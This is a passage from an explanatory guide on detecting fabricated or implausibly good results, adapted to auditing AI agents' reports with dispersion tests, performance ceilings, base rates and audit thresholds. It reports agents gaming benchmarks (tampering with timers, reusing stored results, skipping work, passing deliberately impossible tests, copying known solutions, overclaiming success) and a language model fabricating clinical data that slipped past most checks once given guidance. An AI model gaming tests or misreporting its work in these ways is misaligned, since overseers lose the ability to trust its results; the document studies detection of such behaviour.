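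Both researchers resigned after their institutions investigated. Simonsohn nevertheless changed "fraud" in the draft abstract of *Just Post It* to "suspected fraud" in the published version.

These methods suit delegated work because an agent's records contain more than success rates. Suppose a translation agent reports how long it spent on each text. Its average time doubles in weeks with difficult texts, but the standard deviation is within a second of 40 seconds every week. Real working times would hardly ever have such a constant spread.

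The auditor should also look for values that repeat from batch to batch. Data Colada, a blog about suspicious research data, compared two experiments in which people estimated the size of a coin. When the answers were sorted by size, the first 15 were identical in both experiments.

### Tests for particular patterns

The dispersion test measures total spread. It doesn't use the order of the batches or where results fall relative to a target, but several other tests do.

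The quickest test comes from factory control charts, which plot results in order against lines for the average and for one, two and three standard deviations from it. Under one common rule, 15 points in a row within one standard deviation of the average are a warning sign. If results follow a bell curve, 68% fall in that band, so the chance of 15 in a row is 0.68 to the power of 15, or about 0.3%.

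The chance is higher for whole-number counts. In the 50-task example, one standard deviation is 2.1, so the band covers 43 to 47 successes. An honest agent's weekly count falls in that band 77% of the time, so the chance of 15 such weeks in a row is about 1.8%, six times the rule's figure. The auditor must also take the standard deviation from the baseline, because one calculated from suspiciously even results would be too small and make the band too narrow.

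Results can also be too smooth over time. In *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns* (2003), Getmansky, Lo and Makarov modelled a fund's reported return as a weighted average of its true returns in the current and earlier months. If the true returns are unrelated from month to month, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 reduce the variance to 38% of its true value (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) and give each month's reported return a correlation of 0.55 with the next. This *serial correlation* can come from a manager who moves gains from good months to bad ones, or from rarely traded assets whose latest prices are out of date.

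An agent would produce the same pattern if it held back completed tasks in a good week and reported them in a bad one, but so would an honest agent whose tasks often start in one week and end in the next. With 20 independent batches, the correlation between neighbouring weeks has a standard error of about 0.22, so a correlation of 0.55 would be unlikely to arise by chance. If an agent makes up its results afresh each week, they may have no serial correlation, so the test can help distinguish smoothed results from invented ones.

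Two tests look for results that have crossed a line. Investors use the *bias ratio* to find funds that turn small losses into small gains:

bias ratio = returns from 0 to +1 standard deviation ÷ (1 + returns from −1 standard deviation up to, but not including, 0),

where each part is a number of months. In a long record that follows a bell curve centred on zero, the ratio is close to 1. For large stock indices it is usually between 1 and 1.5, while one sample of funds holding mortgage-backed securities, which are hard to price, averaged 7.7.

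For an agent, the auditor can measure from a target instead of from zero. If an agent with a weekly budget comes in slightly under it in 24 weeks and slightly over it in 5, the ratio is 24 ÷ (5 + 1) = 4. This is high, but a good agent will also have a high ratio. If an agent's results average one standard deviation better than the target, its ratio over a long record will be about 2.5 without any manipulation. The auditor should therefore compare the ratio with those of similar work streams instead of with 1.

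The other test is to check for a gap in the results just below a pass mark and a cluster just above it. In *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, Bollen and Pool (2009) pooled monthly returns from many funds and found far more small gains than small losses. The difference disappeared in the months before an audit, which suggests that managers had been overstating returns and not just avoiding losses.

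Suppose the pass mark for an agent's reports is 80 points, and 40 reports scored within one point of it. If the scores are smoothly distributed, about 20 should be on each side. A split of 31 above and 9 below would happen by chance about once in 3,000 times. However, an agent that revises each report until it passes and then stops will produce the same pattern honestly, so the auditor needs to know whether the agent could see the score while it was working.

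The last pattern is a lack of failures. Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007), in *An Exploratory Test for an Excess of Significant Findings*, added up each study's chance of success and compared the total with the number of studies that succeeded. Suppose an agent runs ten small marketing experiments, each with a 60% chance of detecting a real effect. About six should succeed. Even if every effect is real, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6%. If the agent reports ten successes, it may have invented some results or left out experiments that failed.

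This test is open to dispute when someone applies it after seeing the results. Replication Index, a blog about research statistics, reports that Francis calculated a probability of 0.011 for one article's unbroken run of successful results. Ongchoco, Walter-Terrill and Scholl replied in 2024 that such tests are unsound when applied to a single article, and cited earlier warnings about false alarms.

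### Clinical data fabricated with a language model

Researchers have also tried these methods on data from AI systems. In 2023, Taloni and colleagues showed that the language model GPT-4 could fabricate a clinical dataset to support a false conclusion. In a follow-up, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025), Taloni, Coco and colleagues had a later model, GPT-4o, make 12 datasets for three fictional studies of eye treatments. Of the 304 checks they ran on the datasets, 103 (34%) found signs of fabrication.

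Only some of these signs were statistical. Last digits repeated too often, some measurements had an odd distribution, and measurements that should have been related had correlations below 0.1, a weakness Simonsohn also found in the T-shirt prices. Other signs were factual mistakes, such as patients' names that did not match their gender, wrong ages and first visits at weekends. An auditor who tested only for low variance would have missed most of these signs.

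The researchers then gave detailed instructions for avoiding such flaws to a customised version of the model, and used it to make 12 more datasets. Only 14 of the 304 checks (4.6%) found anything, and four of the datasets passed as authentic. For comparison, 304 checks that each had a 5% false alarm rate would flag honest data about 15 times.

*Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* (2025), which tested GPT-4o for generating artificial data for legitimate research, also found that the model improved with guidance. Its data came close to real surgical records once the researchers gave it those records' summary statistics. An ordinary-looking spread is therefore weak evidence of honesty if the agent had access to the baseline.

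### Repeated looks and many work streams

A test with a 1% false alarm rate will still raise many false alarms if the auditor runs it often. A company that runs it once on each of 40 honest work streams has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. If the company runs five such tests on each stream, it should expect about two false alarms per round.

Repeating the check every week raises the chance of a false alarm. When the results are genuine, the control-chart rule has a 0.3% chance of flagging any particular 15 points, but about a 4% chance of flagging at least one such run over 52 weeks. With the whole-number counts in the example, the chance over 52 weeks is about 17%.

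Auditors may also be running more tests than they report. Someone who looks through charts until one seems odd, and only then tests it, has in effect tested them all. Simonsohn worried about this because he had tested the standard deviations after noticing how similar they were, so he repeated the analysis on other papers. An auditor can likewise test the next batches instead of the ones that prompted the suspicion.

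The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 40 streams at 1%, the auditor tests each stream at 0.025%. With 20 batches, X² must then fall below about 4.5, instead of 7.6, to trigger an audit. The 3.8 in the example still does, but the 6.84 from the mixed-difficulty baseline no longer does.

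This correction lowers the detection rate, so a company with many streams may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flagged streams that are false alarms rather than the chance of any false alarm. The auditor ranks the streams from the smallest p-value to the largest. A stream's p-value is the chance that honest work would be at least as even as that stream. If the limit is 10% and there are 40 streams, the cut-off is 0.25% for the first stream, 0.5% for the second, 0.75% for the third and so on. The auditor finds the last stream on the list whose p-value is under its cut-off, then flags it and every stream above it.

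Neither method suits an auditor who checks every week with no end date. A *sequential test* does, because it keeps a running total. After each batch, the auditor works out how much more likely the result would be if the variance were suspiciously low than if it were normal, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the total. If the normal variance is 4.5, the suspicious one is 0.9 and the average is 45, each batch adds

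0.805 − 0.444 × (successes − 45)².

A week with exactly 45 successes adds 0.805 to the total, and a week with 44 or 46 adds 0.361. A week with 43 or 47 subtracts 0.971, and one with 42 or 48 subtracts 3.19. The auditor orders a deep audit if the total reaches 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. If the baseline is right, an honest stream has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 6.9, however long the auditor watches. The 20 batches in the example bring the total to 8.5. If the normal variance is 2.5, they bring it only to 4.2, and the auditor keeps watching.

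This version is slow to detect an agent that starts well and changes later. Honest batches lower the total by about 1.2 each, so after a year of weekly batches it will be around −62. Batches with the suspicious variance raise it by only 0.4 each, so reaching 6.9 would take more than three years. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart solves this by resetting the total to zero whenever it goes negative, so it typically detects the same change after about 17 batches. With resets, however, every honest stream will eventually cause a false alarm, on average after at least 1,000 batches. That is 19 years for one weekly stream, but a company with 40 streams could have a false alarm every 25 weeks on average.

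## Testing for results better than the task allows

The dispersion test needs months of results, but a single result above the ceiling can justify an audit. If the form-reading agent reports 99%, above its ceiling of 96%, either the report or the ceiling is wrong, and the auditor should find out which.

To find a ceiling, the auditor asks what would stop a perfect worker from doing better. It could be the speed of the machine, the time a necessary step takes, mistakes in the answer key, or the lack of any correct answer. The auditor then estimates how large the error in the ceiling could be and sets the trigger that far above it.

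### Limits set by hardware

Ceilings are most precise for computing speed, because chip makers publish how fast their chips can calculate and move data. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, worked out the shortest possible running times for 235 programs on a graphics chip (GPU) made by their employer, NVIDIA. The chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the limit is the longer of two times:

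shortest time = max(calculations ÷ calculations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second).

One example moves about 126 megabytes of data, which takes 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's top rate of 8 terabytes a second. The arithmetic takes longer, at least 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the lower limit on the run time. If the limit is right, a measured time of 0.03 milliseconds is impossible.

However, the limit can be wrong. Lin and colleagues calculate it from the size of the data, not its contents, so a program could beat it without cheating, for example by taking advantage of repeated values. They therefore treat a time below the limit as a reason to check both the limit and the program.

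Budanaz and colleagues allow a margin instead. Their benchmark flags a program if its running time implies it moved data at more than twice the memory's top speed of 5.3 terabytes a second. For example, a program that adds up a billion eight-byte numbers has to read 8 gigabytes. That takes 1.5 milliseconds at top speed, so the benchmark would flag any time below 0.75 milliseconds. It also flags any speedup above 2,000 on an ordinary processor or 16,000 on a GPU.

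Other checks look for suspicious code and the use of disallowed hardware. Budanaz and colleagues sent 54 of 10,633 graded submissions (0.5%) for manual inspection. That figure covers several kinds of check, not just the one for impossible speeds.

They also relaxed their precautions by timing programs on the same inputs every time. One answer then reached a speedup of 5,309 by reusing stored results, but its speedup on fresh inputs was only 20. The false speedup is above the limit for ordinary processors but below the limit for GPUs, and a false speedup of 500 would have been below both.

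### Gaming below the limit

Lin and colleagues had AI agents write faster versions of the programs in their benchmark. They rejected 589 of the submissions, or 14.5%, based on checks made while the programs ran and a language model's review of the code. The hardware limit did not catch these submissions.

| What the rejected programs did | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Used less precise arithmetic than the problem required | 259 |
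| Interfered with the timer | 134 |
| Did work that the timer did not record | 100 |
| Reused stored results | 67 |
| Other | 29 |

Checking results against the shortest possible running time is a poor way to catch programs that cheat, because honest programs rarely come close to that limit. Suppose the limit is 1 millisecond and the original program takes 3. At the median score in the study, the agent's version would take about 1.73 milliseconds. A program that cheated to reach 1.2 milliseconds would be much faster than that but would still not beat the limit.

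A speedup can also be false because the comparison is unfair. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier benchmark of 250 GPU programs. Programs by the model GPT-5.5 were on average 1.43 times as fast as the standard versions under the benchmark's usual rules, but only 0.88 times as fast under stricter ones.

Much of the difference arose because the standard versions had been running without a common hardware acceleration setting. Turning it on was the only correction that changed the result for 21.2% of the problems. Another 11.6% changed only because of hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative numbers, and 2.4% changed for both reasons. The agent was therefore not to blame for many of the inflated speedups.

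The hidden tests exposed some gaming. One program appeared to run 374 times as fast as the standard version of a function that only replaces negative numbers with zero. A real speedup that large would mean the standard version wasted more than 99% of its running time. The new program had actually skipped the work, and the original test inputs did not reveal it.

After both corrections, 453 programs still beat the standard versions. Two language models read their code and both flagged the same six as suspicious. A manual review confirmed that four of these were gaming the test. The hidden tests may miss other flaws. Budanaz and colleagues found 14 problems in the same benchmark where a program can ignore its input and still pass the stricter check.

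### Work finished too soon

Most delegated work reaches other limits long before those of a chip. Suppose the shop agent has to open 600 web pages and the company's connection allows 60 page requests a minute, so the job takes at least 10 minutes. If the agent reports finishing after 4 minutes, it can have opened at most 240 pages.

Token use also has a minimum. An agent that reads 300 contracts of about 5,000 tokens each must process at least 1.5 million tokens. If the supplier's bill shows 200,000, the agent did not read all the contracts in full.

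The auditor should count only the steps the agent cannot skip or combine, and assume that it does as many of them as possible at the same time. There may still be an innocent explanation. The shop agent might have used pages saved from an earlier run, or found one page that listed the hours of 100 shops. The times and costs should also come from records the agent cannot alter, because 234 of the programs that Lin and colleagues rejected had made their measured times too short.

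### Errors in the data or the answer key

Mistakes in an answer key also limit how high an agent should score, because an agent that is always right will disagree with the key wherever the key is wrong. Suppose an agent sorts 400 customer complaints by topic and the company compares its answers with labels from its staff. If 5% of the labels are wrong, an agent that sorts every complaint correctly will match about 380 labels. An agent that matches 390 may have seen the labels.

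One source of uncertainty is that the number of wrong labels varies by chance. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, a batch of 400 will contain 10 or fewer mistakes about 1 time in 100, and a perfect agent would then match at least 390 of the labels.

Second, the 5% is an estimate. If it comes from rechecking 200 labels and finding 10 mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be from 2.7% to 9%. At 2.7%, a perfect agent would match at least 390 labels nearly half the time. To keep the false alarm rate below 1% in that case, the auditor would have to set the trigger at 397 matches. A ceiling based on label errors is therefore weak unless someone has rechecked many labels.

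An honest agent can also score above such a ceiling by making the same mistakes as the staff, perhaps because both follow an outdated guide, or by guessing correctly. If the illegible 4% of forms each contain a yes-or-no answer, guessing will get about half of them right and raise the form-reading agent's expected ceiling from 96% to 98%.

The labels already known to be wrong are often more useful than the total. A good agent should disagree with most of the 10 wrong labels found in the recheck. If it matches all 10, it has either copied the labels or made the same mistakes, much as Mendel's results matched a wrong prediction.

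### Tasks with no honest solution

On some tasks, an agent that works honestly can score no higher than zero. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by taking programming problems from two existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. One version changes the expected result of a single test, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. Agents are told to put the written instructions first, so they can pass only by violating those instructions.

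GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks in large software projects when one test expected a wrong result, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained programs where one test expected a wrong result, it passed only 2.9%. These results are for 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

A pass proves a violation only if the task is impossible. For the software projects, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on the original correct repair and on the unrepaired program, both of which should have failed. They removed the tasks where either one passed, which was 8.8% of the tasks with one wrong expected result and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. They did not do this check for the short programs because there were no standard solutions.

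Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's pass rate on short programs with contradictory tests from 92% to 1%. The strictest instructions told agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. The loosest told them to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so it is debatable whether a pass under those instructions was cheating.

Giving agents a formal way to stop and ask for human help also reduced pass rates on the software projects with contradictory tests, from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. It made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. An organisation that uses impossible tasks should therefore make it easy for an agent to report that it cannot do them.

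An advantage of these tasks is that nobody has to judge how the agent got its result. When Zhong and colleagues asked language models to look for cheating in the agents' work, the models caught 86–89% of it on the short programs but only 42–65% on the software projects.

A company could use the same idea by adding ten invented shops to the shop agent's list. If the agent confirms opening hours for even one of them, and someone has checked that no real shop has a similar name, that is enough to justify a deep audit. The result won't show how often the agent makes up hours for real shops, because it can do the job honestly for those.

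### Did SWE-bench Pro scores exceed a ceiling?

Organisations can also set impossible tasks by accident. SWE-bench Pro tests whether agents can make changes to real software projects, and its public set has 731 tasks, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation and estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best models' pass rates had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to a summary on the website NeuronFeed.

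A pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks out of 731. If the broken 30% were all impossible, only about 512 tasks would have an honest solution, and at least 75 of the passes would be violations.

Some broken tasks are too lenient rather than impossible. Suppose a task asks an agent to fix how a program handles dates and times, but the tests check only the dates. An agent that fixes only the dates will pass, and so will one that fixes both. Such a task makes poor work look better without lowering the highest achievable score. NeuronFeed reported that human reviewers found tests that checked too little in 9.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's own review agents found them in 4.1%.

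The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that other tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. An agent can sometimes pass these too. If the tests require a function name that the task never mentions, the agent might guess it from other names in the project. It might also have seen the original solution. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the coding test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

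The ceiling therefore depends on how many of the broken tasks an honest agent could pass.

| Broken tasks that a perfect honest agent would pass | Best expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.0% |
| Only the lenient ones, if they are 4.1% of all tasks | 74.1% |
| Only the lenient ones, if they are 9.4% of all tasks | 79.4% |
| The lenient 9.4% and half of the rest | 89.7% |

These figures assume that the lenient tasks have no other faults, but the reviewers often found several faults in one task. A test that checks too little can also require a name that the task doesn't mention, which would lower the ceiling again. The 30% is also an estimate. So although the score of 80.3% is above 70%, there is no good reason to treat 70% as the ceiling.

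An auditor would learn more from looking at individual passes. An agent may come up with one obscure function name by luck, but if it does so on 20 tasks, it has probably seen the answers.

### Tasks without a known ceiling

For many tasks, nobody knows the best possible result, but the auditor can compare new results with the best verified one. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave seven agent set-ups 12 slow programs to speed up. Some of the first results showed speedups of 107.9, 110 and 492.8, far above the highest speedup they verified, which was about 23.5.

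An expert examined the code and the agents' records and found seven cases in which an agent had taken a shortcut specific to the benchmark. Cui and colleagues discarded those results and re-evaluated the cases under stricter rules. Six then had speedups between 1.0 and 13.1, and the seventh produced no valid result.

This audit covered mainly extreme results and relied on one reviewer, so it can't show how common shortcuts were among ordinary results. The reviewer also had to judge what counted as a shortcut. Tuning a program to one kind of data is sound engineering if the company will only ever use that kind, but a shortcut if the program is supposed to work on any data.

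A trigger at twice the best verified speedup would have flagged all three extreme results. However, a more capable agent may beat that record honestly. Records are even less useful for work such as summaries or advice, where the score is often someone's opinion. If an agent's summaries get full marks every week, the auditor should first check whether the grader ever gives lower marks.

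## Setting the threshold when the agent may really be that good

A trigger for results that are too good or too even will sometimes flag an agent that is just very good at its job. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund earned an average of 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). Madoff's fake returns averaged only 15.6% a year in the period that Markopolos studied, so a trigger based only on the level of returns would have flagged Medallion long before Madoff. Markopolos could show that Madoff's returns were too good for the strategy he described, but Renaissance kept its strategy secret, so outsiders could not work out the most that Medallion could plausibly earn.

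The auditor's threshold should therefore depend on how surprising a result is, how common faulty work is, what an audit costs and how much loss it could prevent.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a company has 1,000 work streams and a trigger that flags 60% of the faulty ones and 3% of the honest ones. How far it can trust a flag depends on the *base rate*, the share of work streams that are faulty before any test:

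share of flags that are right = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate.

If 2% of the 1,000 streams are faulty, the trigger flags 12 of the 20 faulty streams and about 29 of the 980 sound ones, so 29% of the streams it flags are faulty. If only 0.1% are faulty, there is one faulty stream, which the trigger has a 60% chance of flagging. It still flags about 30 sound streams, so only 2% of its flags are right.

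Base rates differ widely between fields. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimates that teachers or administrators cheated seriously on tests in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. *Prof. Regan's statistical system* (Regan, 2025) puts the rate of cheating in chess at about 1 in 10,000 in person and about 1 in 50 online. Some kinds of delegated work may have much higher rates, since in 27.4% of ordinary runs in one benchmark, agents claimed more success than they had achieved. A company can best estimate its own rate by auditing a random sample of its work.

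### When an audit is worth its cost

An audit prevents a loss only if the work is faulty, the auditor finds the fault and there is still time to avoid some of the damage. It is worth doing when

probability of a fault × audit detection rate × avoidable loss > cost of the audit.

Suppose a deep audit costs $500 and finds 80% of faults. At the 2% base rate, a flagged stream has a 29% chance of being faulty, so the audit has about a 23% chance of finding a fault. The audit is worth its cost only if finding a fault would avoid a loss of more than about $2,200 ($500 / 0.23). The table gives the same calculation for other base rates.

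| Base rate | Faulty streams flagged | Honest streams flagged | Flags that are right | Avoidable loss must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 24 | 83% | $750 |
| 2% | 12 | 29 | 29% | $2,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 30 | 2% | $32,000 |

The avoidable loss may be much smaller than the total loss. If the shop agent's invented opening hours are already in 10,000 printed leaflets, an audit cannot recover the printing costs, but it can still stop the company from posting the leaflets or giving the agent another list.

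At a base rate of 2%, auditing a stream without waiting for a flag pays for itself only if the avoidable loss exceeds about $31,000. The threshold is almost the same for a flagged stream at a base rate of 0.1%. At that lower rate, a flag from this trigger justifies an audit only if a mistake in the work would be very expensive.

### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold based on the best result so far can go out of date within months. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16%, as the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). That score would have exceeded even a trigger set at 10%, twenty times the March record.

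The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in September the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Only the 62.7% is comparable with other models' scores. A threshold based on results from the standard harness could have flagged the same model just because someone had changed the harness.

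Changes to the test also make thresholds unreliable. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Between those dates, Epoch AI, which runs the test, replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026), so the two scores are not strictly comparable, although the corrections probably explain little of such a large rise.

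Both tests used problems chosen because models could not yet solve them, so agents may improve more slowly at routine work. Some ceilings also last longer than others. A new model still cannot read the 4% of forms that are illegible, but it can easily beat the fastest program that an older model wrote. The auditor should therefore give each threshold an expiry date.

When results jump just after an update, the auditor can rerun the reference tasks. If the new model also does better on those, it has probably improved, and the threshold should rise. If only the work stream results have improved, an audit is more worthwhile.

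### When an agent almost never fails

Tests for too little variation become less useful as agents improve. If an agent succeeds on each task with probability p, its chance of succeeding on all 50 tasks in a batch is p^50.

| Success rate per task | Chance of a flawless batch of 50 | Chance of 20 flawless batches in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | practically zero |
| 99% | 61% | 1 in 23,000 |
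| 99.9% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 90% |

An agent that fabricates its reports can claim a flawless batch every week. It is about 194 times as likely to report one as an honest agent with a 90% success rate, so against that alternative a single flawless batch is strong evidence of fabrication. But it is only 1.05 times as likely to report one as an honest agent with a 99.9% success rate. The auditor would need about 60 flawless batches, more than a year of weekly reports, for that ratio to reach even 20.

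The organisation can get useful variation again by planting harder tasks. Suppose it adds ten tasks, each of which an honest agent has an even chance of completing. An honest agent will complete about five, and its chance of completing all ten is 1 in 1,024. The organisation has to measure their difficulty again after every update, because they may be easy for a new model.

The auditor can also check measures other than success, such as working time. The invoice agent may copy every figure correctly, but it should still take longer on an invoice with 80 lines than on one with three. If it takes the same time on both, its perfect score deserves a closer look.

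### The Chicago retest

In spring 2002, the head of Chicago's schools asked Jacob and Levitt to help choose classrooms for a retest, which let them compare suspiciously good results with really good ones. The original test affected which schools went on probation and which pupils had to attend summer school, so teachers had a reason to cheat.

As Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, explain, they looked for large gains in scores and for four suspicious patterns in pupils' answers:

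- an unlikely block of identical answers
- a high correlation between pupils' answers across the whole test
- a high correlation on just a few questions
- pupils who got hard questions right but easy ones wrong

Specially trained staff retested 117 classrooms three to four weeks after the original test, using a different version and guarding the answer sheets closely. Some classrooms were picked because their answers were suspicious, and others because they had large gains but ordinary answers and so probably had strong teachers. The sample also included a random group and four classrooms named in anonymous tips.

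The table gives each group's average gain over the previous year and how its score changed on the retest. A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a year.

| Group | Classrooms | Reading gain | Reading change on retest | Maths gain | Maths change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
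| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | no retest | no retest |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Random (both subjects together) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | – | – |

In maths, the strong teachers' classes gained almost as much as the most suspicious ones, so no threshold on gains alone could have separated them. Such a threshold would also have missed the 21 classrooms with suspicious answers and ordinary gains. Jacob and Levitt suspected that teachers there had taught their pupils little and cheated to hide it.

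The comparison groups used 41 of the 117 retests, leaving fewer for suspects, but they helped rule out innocent reasons for the falls. Pupils might have tried less hard because staff told them the retest would not affect them, but the random group lost only 2.3 points. Unusually high scores also tend to fall on a second test, but the strong teachers' classes kept nearly all their gains. An auditor can get a similar comparison by examining a few excellent work streams with no other warning signs.

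The city investigated 29 classrooms where scores fell on average by more than a year's progress. A fall that large is strong evidence that the original score was false, though it does not show who changed the answers. The disciplinary cases were still open when Jacob and Levitt published their results.

The retest also showed which warning signs were most useful. Classrooms where pupils often got hard questions right and easy ones wrong lost about 10 points more than others. The equivalent for a repair agent would be reporting success on the hardest repairs while failing the simplest. Blocks of identical answers were a weaker predictor of lost points, although they look damning. The retested classrooms included far more extreme cases than the city as a whole, so these warning signs may perform differently elsewhere.

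### Thresholds in chess

A chess player can cheat by getting moves from a computer program. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) looks for this with a statistical test designed by Regan, a computer scientist. The test compares a player's moves with those that a strong program rates best. Players rated 1400 should match the program on about 39% of moves, and those rated 2800 on about 61%.

The result is a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations by which a player exceeded the performance expected of an honest player with the same rating. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) presume cheating above a z-score of 4.25 online and 5.00 in person, and the player then has to prove innocence. An honest player would reach 4.25 about once in 100,000 times and 5.00 about once in 3.5 million. With other evidence, a score of 2.50 is enough to support the case.

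The threshold is higher for in-person games because cheating is rarer there. If every cheat scored at least 4.25, the odds would be about 1,900 to 1 that an online player with such a score had cheated. FIDE estimates about 1,000 to 1. In person, the odds would be only about 9 to 1, so roughly one player in ten above the threshold would be innocent. Raising the threshold to 5.00 increases the odds to about 350 to 1.

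Such strict thresholds make sense when crossing one creates a presumption of guilt. A threshold that only triggers an audit can be looser, and chess also uses a looser one for screening. Regan's screening test scores every player on the scale of 100 coin tosses, with an expected score of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. An honest player reaches 65 about once in 750 times, so a large tournament should produce one or two such scores. Regan advises arbiters, who supervise the games, to watch these players more closely without being alarmed.

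Arbiters can ask for the full test if one of the leaders scores above 70. Honest players do so about once in 30,000 times. FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 player records a year, so about three honest players a year should score above 70. In 2023 a player rated in the 1400s scored 75 but won only 4 points from 9 games, which would be a poor result for someone who was cheating.

The full test takes hours per game because it examines the positions the player faced. Most often, it shows that the best moves were unusually obvious, which lowers the z-score. An auditor does the same thing when checking whether an agent's tasks were unusually easy that week.

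### Individual limits in sport

Sports bodies used to test for blood doping with one limit for all men and another for all women. A man was suspected of doping if red cells made up more than 50% of his blood. Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić (2024), in *Athlete biological passport*, cite research in which 3.9% of male non-athletes were naturally above 51%, compared with 10.4% of elite male rowers. The limit was therefore more likely to flag an elite rower than a non-athlete, and athletes who doped could stay just under it.

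In 2009 the World Anti-Doping Agency introduced the athlete biological passport, which compares athletes with their own earlier results. The limits for the first sample come from the general population, and software recalculates them for the individual after every sample, according to *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables*. The software flags a single value that would occur naturally at most once in 100 times, or a sequence of values that would occur at most once in 1,000. Three experts then consider explanations such as illness, altitude training or a blood donation before deciding whether the results indicate doping.

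Individual limits also raise false alarms. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* describes an athlete with 43 valid samples. Two of his haemoglobin values fell outside his own limits, one because of a legal blood donation, but none fell outside the normal population range. If each sample has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a clean athlete has a 35% chance of at least one in 43 samples. This calculation does not settle his case, which also involved two unusual measurements of young red blood cells.

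Expert reviewers make mistakes too. In *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*, two reviewers each assessed 47 passports from cyclists who had received either a placebo or EPO, a drug that increases the number of red blood cells. Each reviewer identified 91.3% of the doped cyclists. One suspected none of the clean cyclists, and the other suspected 4.2% of them. About half of the cyclists in the study had doped. If only 2% had, the second reviewer would have been right about 31% of suspects. In practice, reviewers concentrate on passports that the software has flagged, where doping should be more common.

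An auditor can set individual limits for an agent that is better than its peers. If audits have confirmed that it succeeds on 98% of its tasks, another week at 98% is no reason for an alarm, even if similar agents manage only 90%. But the history has to come from audited work, not from the agent's own reports. After a major update, the auditor can base the first limits on similar agents, much as a new athlete's first limits are based on the general population. Widening the limits reduces false alarms but makes real problems harder to detect. Dragčević and colleagues point out that in drug testing, allowing for more natural anomalies makes small doses harder to detect.

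### One strict threshold or two stages

The company with 1,000 work streams could avoid most false alarms by making its trigger stricter. Suppose a strict version flags only 0.1% of honest streams but also only 30% of faulty ones. The company could instead keep the looser trigger and have someone do a quick $20 check of each flagged stream before ordering a deep audit. Suppose the checker refers 90% of the faulty streams and 10% of the honest ones for audit. If 2% of all streams are faulty, the average results would be as follows.

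| Rule | Deep audits | Faults found | Total cost | Cost per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict trigger | 7 | 4.8 | $3,500 | $730 |
| Loose trigger | 41 | 9.6 | $20,700 | $2,200 |
| Loose trigger and quick check | 14 | 8.6 | $7,700 | $890 |

The strict trigger costs the least per fault found but misses most of the faulty streams. The two-stage rule finds another 3.8 faults at about $1,100 each. Auditing every flagged stream without the quick check finds only one more fault, for an extra $13,000. The two-stage rule is therefore the best of the three if a typical fault would cause between about $1,100 and $13,500 in avoidable losses.

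If faults are rarer, the strict trigger is the best choice over a wider range. At a base rate of 0.1%, the two-stage rule costs about $9,000 for each extra fault it finds.

These figures assume that the quick check can still tell honest streams from faulty ones after the trigger has flagged both. It will do that badly if it measures the same thing as the trigger. In Chicago, the pattern of answers was useful because it added information that the gains lacked. For an agent, the quick check might compare the agent's working time with the number of pages it claims to have read, or look for a recent change in the model or the tasks.

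### What a flag should cost the worker

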